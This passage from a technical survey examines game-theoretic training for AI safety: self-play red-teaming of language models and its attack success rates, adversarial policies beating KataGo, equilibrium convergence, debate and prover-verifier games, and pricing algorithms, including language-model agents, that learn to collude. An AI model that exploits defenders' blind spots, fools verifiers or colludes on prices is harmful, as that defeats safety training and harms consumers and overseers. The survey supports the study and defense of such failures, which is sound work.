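| Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | 30.3% | 17.9% | 80% |
| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | 36.5% | 2.3% | 85.4% |
| AdvGame (*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*) | 38.6% | 1.2% | 25.3% |
| AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 23.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% |

The table's figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different judges and attacks. The two highest figures come from a test of multi-turn conversations that the other two studies didn't run. For MAGIC, an attack in that test counts as successful if any of ten attempts works. But every method produced a defender that did far worse on at least one other test than on WildGuardTest.

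Progress within the training game was a poor guide to how well defenders resisted attacks from outside it. Liu and colleagues found that their defender's rate of harmless answers stabilised near 100% during training. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and concluded that the game had gradually reached an equilibrium. Yet one single-turn attack from outside their training still succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75% before training. The game had therefore reached an equilibrium, at most, for the kind of attacker they were training.

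The effect of the attacker's limits is especially clear in AdvGame, which by design trained its defender only against attacks written in readable language. Two outside attacks of that kind succeeded against this defender 7.2% and 10.0% of the time. An outside attack that produces unreadable text succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam's defender (23.4%).

Attackers can also come to use a narrower range of attacks as they train. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a few ways to frame a request, and suggest that this may explain why their defender was weak against unfamiliar attacks. Attacks may stay more varied if the attacker has to adapt to a changing defender. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.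 Even so, the self-play attacks were only about as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics, from a list of 35.

Results also differ between runs of the same method. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated their training with three random seeds. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, the average attack success rate was 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Without the attacker's head start, the average rose to 32.1% and the standard deviation to 16.9 points. These runs stopped after 300 steps, but rewards in their plotted example run took about 500 steps to settle, so stopping early may explain some of the variation. Three seeds are too few to estimate the worst run a developer might get.

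Training against a weaker attacker doesn't always give a defender a worse safety score. In tests by Wen and colleagues, a defender trained against a frozen attacker gave harmful answers to 12.7% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, compared with 19.8% for the full method, which trains both models. But it also complied with fewer harmless requests (81.2% compared with 94.5% on one test). Part of the benefit of training both models may therefore be a better balance between safety and usefulness.

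### Fooling a limited opponent

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has the same weakness, and there is a theorem about it. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Training aims for the point where the discriminator can do no better than guess. If the discriminator could use any function, reaching that point would mean the generator had matched the full variety of real images.

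Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator of limited size can't guarantee that the generator matches the real distribution. Suppose the generator only repeats a fixed collection of real images. A discriminator with n parameters can't distinguish its output from the real distribution by more than a margin ε once the collection has roughly n/ε² images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, that is about 100 million images, but the number of distinct kinds of image in the real distribution may grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

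Giving the discriminator more training examples doesn't help, because the limit is its size. The two networks can be at an approximate equilibrium by the usual definition, since no discriminator of that size could do much better, even though the generator still lacks the variety that the equilibrium was supposed to ensure. Arora and colleagues also showed that a suitable mixture of generators always achieves such an approximate equilibrium, whatever the real distribution looks like.

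The theorem shows that even after training has succeeded completely, with the defender at equilibrium with every attacker that a certain network could represent, the defender can still fail against a larger attacker. It doesn't establish how many harmful prompts an attacker of a given size would miss.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go should be a favourable case for training by self-play because the game is zero-sum, the rules determine the winner, and the attacker can only make legal moves. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned through self-play and played far better than any human.

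In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search (looking ahead before each move). Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that blocked this weakness, a second attacker exploited a different one. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human amateurs could beat these attackers, so the attackers won by exploiting specific weaknesses rather than by being better at Go.

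A win rate like this gives only a lower bound on the equilibrium gap because, as Wang and colleagues stress, a better attacker might exist. When KataGo plays a copy of itself and the two alternate colours, each wins half the games. An opponent that switched to the second attacker's policy would raise its win rate from 50% to 97%, so the gap is at least 0.47 in winning probability, close to the maximum possible gain of 0.5. After years of self-play, KataGo was superhuman but still almost as exploitable as a player can be.

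*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first, which the developer of the Go program KataGo had already tried, adds positions from known attacks to the training games. The original attacker won no games against the retrained program. After further training, which took 8% as much computing power as the defence, the attacker won 92% of games.

Later versions of KataGo trained on more of these positions, but new attackers kept finding weaknesses. Examining more positions per move gave KataGo some protection. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that one new attacker beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and in 27% when it examined 65,536. The developer then added positions from this attack to the training data. Another attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when KataGo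 examined 65,536 positions per move.

The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds, much as the language-model methods do. With enough search, the final defender lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The next attacker, trained with 26% as much computing power as the defender, beat it in 90% of games. Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker with no access to the earlier rounds. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. The nine rounds made the program harder to exploit, but by much less than tests against past attackers suggested.

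The third defence used a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the original design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it, even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only against a copy with the same blind spots has little reason to explore.

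*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) also found that agents can perform similarly in ordinary play and still differ greatly against an opponent trained to exploit them. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, agents that were closely matched in direct games differed by 28 percentage points against such an opponent, though this result comes from only one run per defence.

Language models can refuse requests, which Go programs cannot do. This may make it easier to protect a model against the worst attacks, though it would make the model somewhat less useful. But finding attacks to train against could still take far more computing power than training the model to resist them, as it did in Go. Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any fixed attack took little computing power, but in their nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as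 much as training the defender. They suggest that more efficient ways to generate varied attacks, or training against a population of opponents, might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

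## Does training settle near an equilibrium, and how long does it take?

Simple competitive training often circles an equilibrium instead of settling there. Better learning rules settle in two-player zero-sum games, but slowly. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes 10,000 games or 100 million, depending on what the players observe. Researchers know of no efficient method that always reaches an equilibrium outside zero-sum games, or for neural networks even within them.

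### Circling by calculation

One player chooses a number x to lower the payoff xy, and the other chooses y to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Matching pennies has the same form. If x and y are the amounts by which the players' chances of showing heads exceed one half, Even wins 4xy per round on average.

In gradient training, each player follows the slope of the payoff at the current point. The slope is y for the first player and x for the second. If both move at once with a step size of 0.1, then

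new x = x − 0.1y and new y = y + 0.1x.

The squares of these add up to 1.01(x² + y²), so the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps, the players have gone round the equilibrium about one and a half times and are 64% further from it than at the start.

Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it. With a step size of 0.01, the same journey takes 1,000 steps and leaves the players 5% further from the equilibrium than when they started. With infinitely small steps, they would follow a circle.

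The average of the points on the path is only 0.26 from equilibrium, although no single point is closer than 1. Each step changes y by 0.1x, so the x values add up to ten times the total change in y. Over the 100 steps, the path goes from x = 1 and y = 0 to about x = −1.41 and y = −0.85, so the x values add up to about −8.5 and their average is about −0.08. The same reasoning gives an average y of 0.24.

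### Low regret without settling

In the earlier example, a claimant chose between honesty and bluffing, and a checker could check without paying anything. Suppose the checker now pays the claimant 0.1 whenever it checks an honest claim. At equilibrium, the claimant bluffs 4.8% of the time and the checker checks 48% of the time. If the claimant bluffs less often than that, checking lowers the checker's expected payoff, so it checks less often. Bluffing then becomes profitable again.

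*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies learners that favour the actions that would have earned the most so far, with a regularising term that keeps them from jumping straight to a single action. It models learning in continuous time, as if each step were infinitely small. For zero-sum games where some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, it proves that almost every path returns again and again to points arbitrarily close to its start.

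The proof uses two properties of the learning process. The process preserves volume in a space of accumulated payoffs, so a cluster of starting points can't shrink to a single point. It also keeps a certain measure of distance from equilibrium constant, so the paths stay bounded.

In the bluffing game, a standard learner of this kind follows a closed loop. If both players start at 50%, the claimant's bluffing rate returns to 50% in every cycle, while its average over the whole run approaches 4.8%. Irving and colleagues worried about this cycling between honesty and lying, and a later section covers experiments that look for it in trained debaters.

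You can't tell from regret whether the players' policies have stopped circling. The learners that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied keep circling even though their average regret shrinks very fast, in proportion to 1/t. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, total regret per round exactly equals the sum of what each player could gain by switching from their average policy, so it measures only the average policies and not the last ones.

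With steps of ordinary size, learners can move away from an equilibrium instead of circling it. Multiplicative weights, a common learning rule, multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's payoff. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this rule moves away from equilibria that use every action and towards the boundary, where some action has almost no probability. Decreasing the step size over time doesn't prevent this. In matching pennies, every point on the boundary has an equilibrium gap of at least 2/3.

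Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that their learners can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. Debate protocols that rely on random checks don't meet this condition if both debaters have to learn, because the checker must randomise.

### A safety limit that holds only on average

The same cycling can occur when a developer trains just one model. Suppose a model should break a rule in at most 5% of conversations. A common approach is to subtract a penalty from the model's reward. The penalty is a multiplier times the amount by which the violation rate exceeds 5%. The multiplier rises when the violation rate is above 5% and falls when it is below. The model and the multiplier are then the two players in a zero-sum game.

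If the multiplier goes up or down by a fixed step size times the excess, then over a whole run

average violation rate = 5% + (change in the multiplier) / (step size × number of updates).

This is the same calculation that gave the average x above, and it assumes that the multiplier never reaches its floor of zero. As long as the multiplier stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the average rate approaches the limit however much the rate varies from one checkpoint to the next.

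Checkpoints that alternate between breaking the rule 2% and 8% of the time meet the limit on average, but half of them exceed it. A run would also meet the limit on average if nine checkpoints out of ten broke the rule 1% of the time and the tenth broke it 41% of the time. The last checkpoint could be any of these, so a developer who ships it could ship one that exceeds the limit.

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning call this error cancellation, because a model that is stricter than necessary at one point makes up for a breach at another. For the run that alternates between 2% and 8%, the average excess is 0, but a measure that counts only the breaches gives 1.5 percentage points. Drawing a checkpoint at random for each conversation would bring the overall rate to 5%, but half of the conversations would still involve a model that breaks the rule 8% of the time.

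### Preferences that form a circle

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. The usual method fits a score to each answer, but no set of scores can represent preferences that go in a circle. For example, a panel might prefer a detailed answer to a short one, the short one to a cautious one, and the cautious one to the detailed one.

*Nash learning from human feedback*, a method for training language models, instead treats the comparison as a game in which two policies each offer an answer and the one people prefer wins. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the payoff table as skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the players reverses the sign of the payoff. Neither side has an advantage, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In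 the example, that policy gives each kind of answer a third of the time.

Training can easily miss this policy. If a model always learns the best reply to its previous version, it cycles from detailed to cautious to short and back. A chart of win rates against the previous checkpoint would show constant progress because each version beats its predecessor, even though each also loses to one of the other two.

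### Methods that spiral inwards

Small changes to the learning rule can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. In the extragradient method, each player takes a trial step, calculates the slope at the point where both players would land, and then uses that slope to step from its original position, so each step needs two slope calculations instead of one. On the payoff xy with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.9901. After 100 steps the players are 39% closer to equilibrium, whereas simple gradient steps took them 64% further away.

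Optimistic methods avoid the second calculation by predicting the next slope as twice the latest slope minus the one before. On xy, 100 optimistic steps also bring the players about 39% closer to equilibrium. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, extended this approach to multiplicative weights and proved that the last iterate converges in a class of problems that includes zero-sum games.

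Convergence can still be very slow. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the optimistic version of multiplicative weights can take arbitrarily long, depending on the payoffs. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* proves a more encouraging result for a related method that looks far ahead but takes small steps. In games with a single equilibrium, the gap eventually shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step, though that percentage depends on the game and may be tiny.

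#### Regularisation and the gap it leaves

Regularised methods change the payoff instead. Adding a penalty of 0.05x² for the first player and 0.05y² for the second makes ordinary gradient steps on xy converge exactly as fast as extragradient steps. This works because the penalty pulls both players towards 0, which is the equilibrium of this game. In most games the equilibrium is somewhere else, so the penalty pulls the players towards the wrong point.

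A common way to modify the game is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards a player for spreading its probability over many actions. The entropy of a policy over N actions is between 0 and ln N. At the equilibrium of the modified game, no player can gain by switching, so switching can raise a player's original payoff by at most the entropy bonus the player loses. This gain is therefore at most the weight on the bonus times ln N, which is about 0.07 for a weight of 0.01 and 1,000 actions.

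The actual gap can come fairly close to this. If one action beats the other 999 by 0.055, the player's best policy with the bonus picks that action only 20% of the time and loses about 0.044. This gap remains even if training reaches the modified equilibrium exactly.

Language-model training usually penalises drift from the original model instead. By the same argument, a player could gain up to the penalty's weight times −ln q by switching to an answer to which the original model gave probability q. For a weight of 0.01 and an answer with a one-in-a-million chance, the gain could be up to about 0.14. Such training is therefore most likely to miss better answers that the original model almost never gave.

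A developer can lower the weight during training, but this slows convergence. Cai and colleagues report a convergence rate of only T^(−1/4) over T rounds with a gradually shrinking weight, even when players could see the expected payoff of every action. COMAL, a method for language models, instead solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference model, and solves again. At each stage the penalty pulls towards the latest solution rather than the original model, so its bias can fade without the weight going to zero.

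#### Playing the average

Cai and colleagues showed how to turn a method whose average iterate converges into one whose last iterate converges. Each player updates an internal policy in the usual way but plays the running average of its internal policies. The update requires the payoffs against the opponent's latest internal policy, which the opponent doesn't play. In round t, a player can recover these by multiplying its latest payoffs by t and subtracting t − 1 times the previous round's payoffs.

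The subtraction works because a mixture of two policies earns the corresponding mixture of their payoffs. Averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't produce such a mixture, and Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) remark in *The Harder Path* that it isn't clear how to compute the average of neural network policies.

### How many games the guarantees require

The speed of convergence depends heavily on what the players learn from each round. Under gradient feedback, the most informative case, each player learns the expected payoff of each of its actions against the opponent's current policy. Under bandit feedback, a player learns only the payoff of the action it took. In an intermediate case, it also learns the opponent's action.

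Fiegel and colleagues showed in 2025 why bandit feedback is so restrictive. In a game like matching pennies, the payoffs might be off by a small unknown amount, either ε or −ε. Even's best policy depends on the sign, but Odd's is half heads and half tails in both cases. If Odd plays that policy, Even's two actions earn the same, so Even can't find out which game it is in.

Even learns something only when Odd strays from its equilibrium policy. If Odd strays by δ, Even needs about 1/(δε)² rounds to tell the two games apart:

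- If Odd can stray as far as it likes, this takes about 1/ε² rounds.
- If the gap must stay near ε in every round, δ can be no larger than about ε, and learning takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds.
- If Odd can stray widely in a fraction ε of rounds, which adds only about ε to the average gap, learning takes about 1/ε³ rounds.

Play that is good enough to deploy at every moment gives poor data for further learning. This obstacle disappears if Even can see what Odd did, because Even can then estimate each entry of the payoff table separately.

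The table below gives the best rates for the last iterate in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, and the number of rounds each requires. It omits constants, logarithms and the number of actions. The last column uses the gap of 2.4 millionths from the prover-estimator debate example.

| What a player observes | Gap after T rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | Rounds for 2.4 millionths |
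|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of each of its actions | T^(−1) | 100 | 410,000 |
| Its payoff and both players' actions | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 | 170 billion |
| Its payoff only (expected gap) | T^(−1/3) | 1 million | 7 × 10^16 |
| Its payoff only (gap at every round, with high probability) | T^(−1/4) | 100 million | 3 × 10^22 |

All these rates bound the sum of the two players' possible gains, which is at least as large as the equilibrium gap. The first rate comes from Cai and colleagues. A round in that row isn't a single game, because estimating the expected payoff of every action would take many games.

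The last row has a lower bound from *The Harder Path* and a method that matches it. In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) add a regulariser that they weaken over time. It grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, so every action keeps being tried. Their guarantee covers every round at once, so a developer wouldn't have to decide in advance when to stop. They also extend the result to games with several moves, such as card games. They expect the constants in the proof to be high but conjecture that practical ones would be reasonable.

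Debate training best fits the second row, because the developer records both debaters' statements. Hait and colleagues were the first to reach the rate in that row, with a bound that also grows with the square of the number of actions, d. Their method re-estimates the payoff table at the end of each training phase, solves a regularised version of the estimated game, and doubles the length of the next phase. They tested it for 10 million rounds on two simulated security games, the larger with a 39-by-35 payoff table. It reached smaller gaps than five other methods, and for most of the methods the gap shrank at about the predicted rate.

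*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) then reduced the factor d² to √d and showed that no method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. So with 1,000 actions, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 10 million games instead of 10,000, and reaching a gap of 2.4 millionths takes about 170 trillion.

In a debate, an action can be any text up to the length limit, so d is far too large for this bound to be useful. The lower bound applies to payoff tables with no pattern, where trying one action gives no information about the others. Language model training relies on similar arguments earning similar rewards, so it may be much faster. But none of these theorems assumes such a pattern, so none gives a realistic upper or lower estimate of training time for debate.

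Under the T^(−1/2) rate, making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many games. A gap of 0.0001, which limited the error in competing forecasts to about 1 percentage point, would take 100 million games. At one cent per debate, 170 billion debates would cost $1.7 billion.

Games with many situations raise a further problem because a player has to learn what to do in each one. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves a convergence rate of T^(−1/4) for games in which actions also determine the next situation and players see only their own payoffs and the situations. The proof assumes that play reaches every situation within a limited expected time, whatever policies the players use. The method relies on this assumption because it revises its estimates of future rewards only after every situation has come up.

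Debate doesn't satisfy that assumption. If a debater never makes a certain argument, the debate never reaches the replies to it, however long training lasts. So the theorem may not cover the rare situations in which a model's behaviour matters most for safety.

### Rules that can't converge in every game

These rates all apply to two-player zero-sum games. For other games, Hart and Mas-Colell proved some of the earliest impossibility results in 2003, according to *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022). They concern uncoupled learning, in which each player adjusts its policy without using the other players' payoffs. No smooth, deterministic rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game. Most training of separate models is uncoupled, since each model learns from its own reward. The result doesn't rule out convergence in two-player zero-sum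 games, where a player's own payoffs also determine its opponent's.

Milionis and colleagues proved a broader result that also covers coupled rules. They used a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. A learning rule that carried every starting point steadily into that loop would continuously shrink a solid region onto a ring, which is topologically impossible. Some starting points must therefore end up elsewhere or keep moving. They also found nearby games, with payoffs between 0 and 1, in which no rule converges in the same sense even to the set of policies with a gap below about 0.09.

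The proof covers rules in which the current policies completely determine the next ones. Real training usually adds randomness by sampling games, and many optimisers also use information from past updates. Milionis and colleagues point out that some random rules almost certainly converge to approximate equilibria. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a neural network must fail to converge.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) narrowed the result further. The original game relies on an exact numerical coincidence that almost all games lack. In games without it, some rules do converge to an equilibrium from every starting point. The simplest is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but calculating even one step requires finding the equilibrium first.

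Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is general. They believe that if some rule always converged and each of its steps were easy to compute, then finding equilibria would be easy too, even if the rule took exponentially many steps. They proved versions of the conjecture for two families of rules and for any rule with an easily computed measure of progress. They also showed that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle the whole conjecture.

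### How hard the computation is

Computing an equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-hard, and so is computing an approximate one if the allowed error shrinks as an inverse polynomial in the size of the game. Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* that both problems remain PPAD-hard even when every payoff is 0 or 1 and the payoff tables have at most three 1s in any row or column. With at most two, the problem becomes easy.

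For a fixed gap, two-player games are easier. If each player has n actions, a known algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in roughly n^(log n) steps, which is more than any fixed power of n but far less than exponential. For games with many players, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when a small fixed gap is allowed.

#### What the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

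The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 by finding faster algorithms. None of the impossibility and PPAD-hardness results above depends on it. Milionis and colleagues' result is topological, and Biggar and colleagues' conclusions rest on other standard assumptions, such as that P differs from PPAD.

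There is doubt about a related result, that no algorithm can find an equilibrium of a two-player game to within a fixed gap much faster than n^(log n). The proof assumes a version of the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which concerns a problem called End-of-a-Line. In this problem, one follows a path through an enormous graph to find another end. The hypothesis is that solving an instance of size n takes about 2^n steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

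Any instance of End-of-a-Line can be rewritten as a 3-SAT formula of about the same size, so the new algorithms speed up this problem too. They would refute the PPAD version of the assumption along with the original if its lower bound were fully exponential. Because the bound allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent, they refute it only if they save more than such factors. If the PPAD version is false, we lose this reason for thinking that there is no faster way to find equilibria, but we still don't have a faster way.

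#### Zero-sum games between networks

Two-player zero-sum games are easy to solve if each player can choose any probability distribution over a list of actions, because the payoff is then linear in each player's probabilities. The payoff is no longer linear when the players choose a network's weights instead.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which one side chooses some variables to lower a payoff and the other chooses the rest to raise it. Each variable is confined to a fixed range, and each term of the payoff multiplies at most two variables. The paper proves that finding even an approximate stationary point, where neither side can improve its result by following the payoff's slope, is PPAD-hard.

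The payoff xy also has this form, but it is easy to solve because it multiplies one side's variable by the other's. The difficulty comes from products of two variables on the same side. A neural network has many such interactions, since the effect of one weight depends on the others. A game such as debate can therefore be easy to solve in principle as a choice among all possible policies, but hard to solve by adjusting weights.

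Hardness results describe the worst games of a given kind, and the designer of a debate protocol can choose an easier game. Some designs avoid the problem by training only one player. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, when ordinary software plays Bob, Alice has no learning opponent, so the two players can't circle an equilibrium by repeatedly adapting to each other.

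## Does the starting point decide which equilibrium is reached?

When a game has several equilibria, the starting policies often determine which one training reaches, although the learning rule, the order of play and chance can matter as much. A small equilibrium gap doesn't show which equilibrium the models are near, which is a problem for any safety guarantee that holds at only some equilibria.

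### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A lone stag hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter always earns 3. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

Suppose a large population plays this game in random pairs, and whichever choice earns more becomes more common. Everyone ends up hunting stag if more than 75% do so at the start, and hunting hare if fewer than 75% hunt stag. For example, if 70% hunt stag at the start, a stag hunter earns 2.8 on average, which is less than a hare hunter earns, so people switch to hare. If 80% hunt stag, a stag hunter earns 3.2, which is more than a hare hunter earns, so people switch to stag.

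The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Here the basin for hare covers three quarters of the range, even though everyone would earn more if they all hunted stag.

The equilibrium gap is a poor predictor of which equilibrium learning will reach. If two players each hunt stag 74% of the time, either could gain only 0.03 by always hunting hare. As they keep learning, the gap rises to 0.56, then falls to 0 when both always hunt hare. A developer who stopped training at 74% would see a small gap and mostly stag hunting, but further training would lead the players to hunt only hare.

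### Why zero-sum games are safer

The starting point matters less in two-player zero-sum games, because all exact equilibria have the same value. Each player's equilibrium policy secures that value against any opponent. A developer could therefore pair a debater from one equilibrium with the opposing debater from another, and the two would still be in equilibrium.

This protects the payoff but not behaviour in situations that rarely or never arise, where a model may keep doing whatever it did at the start.

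Two runs with different starting weights can each stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps, but one of the resulting policies may be much easier to exploit than the other.

The protection also applies only to two-player games. Adding a third player who makes no choices and pays the hunters' winnings would make the stag hunt zero-sum without changing how the hunters learn. The scores in Hudson's prediction game also add up to zero, but with three or more predictors and a decision-maker who averages their forecasts, some equilibria are honest and others aren't. The predictors' initial forecasts could then determine which kind they reach.

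### A verifier that ignores the prover

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game with a similar coordination problem. A verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A more capable prover sends it a message and earns reward if the verifier says yes, whatever the correct answer is. Ideally, the verifier learns to accept only valid proofs, and the prover learns to supply them when the answer is yes.

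In one bad equilibrium, the verifier ignores the prover's messages. The prover then gains nothing by sending useful messages, and the verifier gains nothing by reading them while those messages are useless, so neither can reach the better equilibrium by changing its strategy alone.

This bad equilibrium disappears if the verifier commits to a policy before seeing the question and the prover then responds. A verifier that anticipates the response will commit to checking proofs, because the prover will then supply them. If the prover commits first, its best policy can be to send messages that reveal nothing. The prover's penalty grows without limit as the verifier becomes certain of a no, so its average penalty is lower when the verifier always has to guess than when the verifier is certain of a no half the time.

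In a very simple version of the game, Anil and colleagues proved that the order of play matters more than the starting point. From any starting policies that give every allowed message some chance, gradient descent produces useful proofs if both players learn at the same time, and useless messages if the prover moves first. The proof for simultaneous learning assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

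The starting policy mattered more in a harder task, where the prover told the verifier which part of an image to check for a plus sign of a particular colour. Anil and colleagues first trained the prover to solve the task itself, so that its early messages would be informative and the verifier less likely to ignore them. Stopping this pretraining at about 80% accuracy made the later game much faster to learn, but continuing until the prover stopped improving made the results worse. They describe pretraining as helpful but not essential.

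When the resulting verifier answered yes, it was right 99% of the time, even when the researchers optimised messages directly to fool it. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover was never right against such messages. But the successful verifier was the best checkpoint from the best of four runs, and performance fluctuated throughout training, so the 99% figure doesn't show how often a run would end badly.

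### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Economists have studied equilibrium selection in detail in algorithms that set prices. If two firms compete only once, each has a reason to undercut the other, but if they compete repeatedly, high prices can also be an equilibrium because each firm can punish the other for undercutting. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games establishes which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which one a learner will reach.

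In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that set prices using Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the algorithms earned on average 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

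The initial table had little to do with this. In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, initial estimates typically counted for only about 3% of the final ones. Even so, 1,000 sessions with that setting ended in different ways:

| Final behaviour | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Both firms charge the same constant price | 28% |
| Each firm charges a different constant price | 37% |
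| Prices alternate between two combinations | 24% |
| Prices follow a longer cycle | 12% |

Calvano and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the history of each session, including which prices the algorithms happened to try. In about half the sessions, both algorithms played best responses in the situations that arose, but they almost never did so in every possible situation.

#### When initial values matter

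For other learners, initial values can decide which equilibrium is reached. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a Q-learner that plays against a copy of itself and begins by always defecting. As it defects, its estimated value for defecting approaches the value of permanent mutual defection. If its initial estimate for cooperating is higher than that, it eventually tries cooperating. They proved that, with suitably optimistic initial values, it then learns to keep cooperating. If the initial estimate for cooperating is lower and the learner never explores, it defects forever. Two models can therefore behave identically at the start of training and still reach opposite equilibria.

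High prices can also persist without being an equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) considers Q-learners that start with every estimate at zero and eventually stop experimenting. If all of them happen to charge the high price throughout the experimental phase, they never learn that undercutting is profitable, so they charge the high price forever. A competitive price can become permanent in the same way. If the initial estimates are random instead, and the learners revise them only slightly while experimenting, a price that those estimates favour can also become permanent.

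Chica and colleagues proved that these outcomes are possible but did not estimate how common they are. For two firms with 15 prices and a table of zeros, the proof's lower bound on the probability is at most about 1 in 50,000. Such a run would look finished even though a firm could still gain by undercutting. A later section covers how too little exploration can hide a large equilibrium gap.

The effect of more exploration varies between studies. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes work in which Q-learners that explored enough didn't collude. But in simulations by Calvano and colleagues, profits tended to be highest when the algorithms explored extensively.

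The learning rule also affects the outcome. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where customers buy only from the cheapest seller. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. But when both firms used UCB, a rule that favours options it hasn't tried much, prices stayed close to the maximum. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that algorithms based on neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning, but only in some runs.

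#### Language models that set prices

Language models start with habits and knowledge from earlier training, and a prompt can change their behaviour from the first round. In the study by Bichler and colleagues, some agents read a raw record of recent periods, including their rival's prices, and chose one price per period. These agents kept prices high when they played each other. Other agents read only a summary and chose a set of probabilities over prices every 25 periods, and their prices moved towards the competitive level. The two setups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause.

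*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices close to cost, almost 30% below the equilibrium price for firms that compete only once. The agents in these studies adapt by reading the history of play, and their weights don't change. The results show that a model's instructions and inputs can strongly affect the outcome, but further training in the game might lead to a different one.

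### Drift in the ultimatum game

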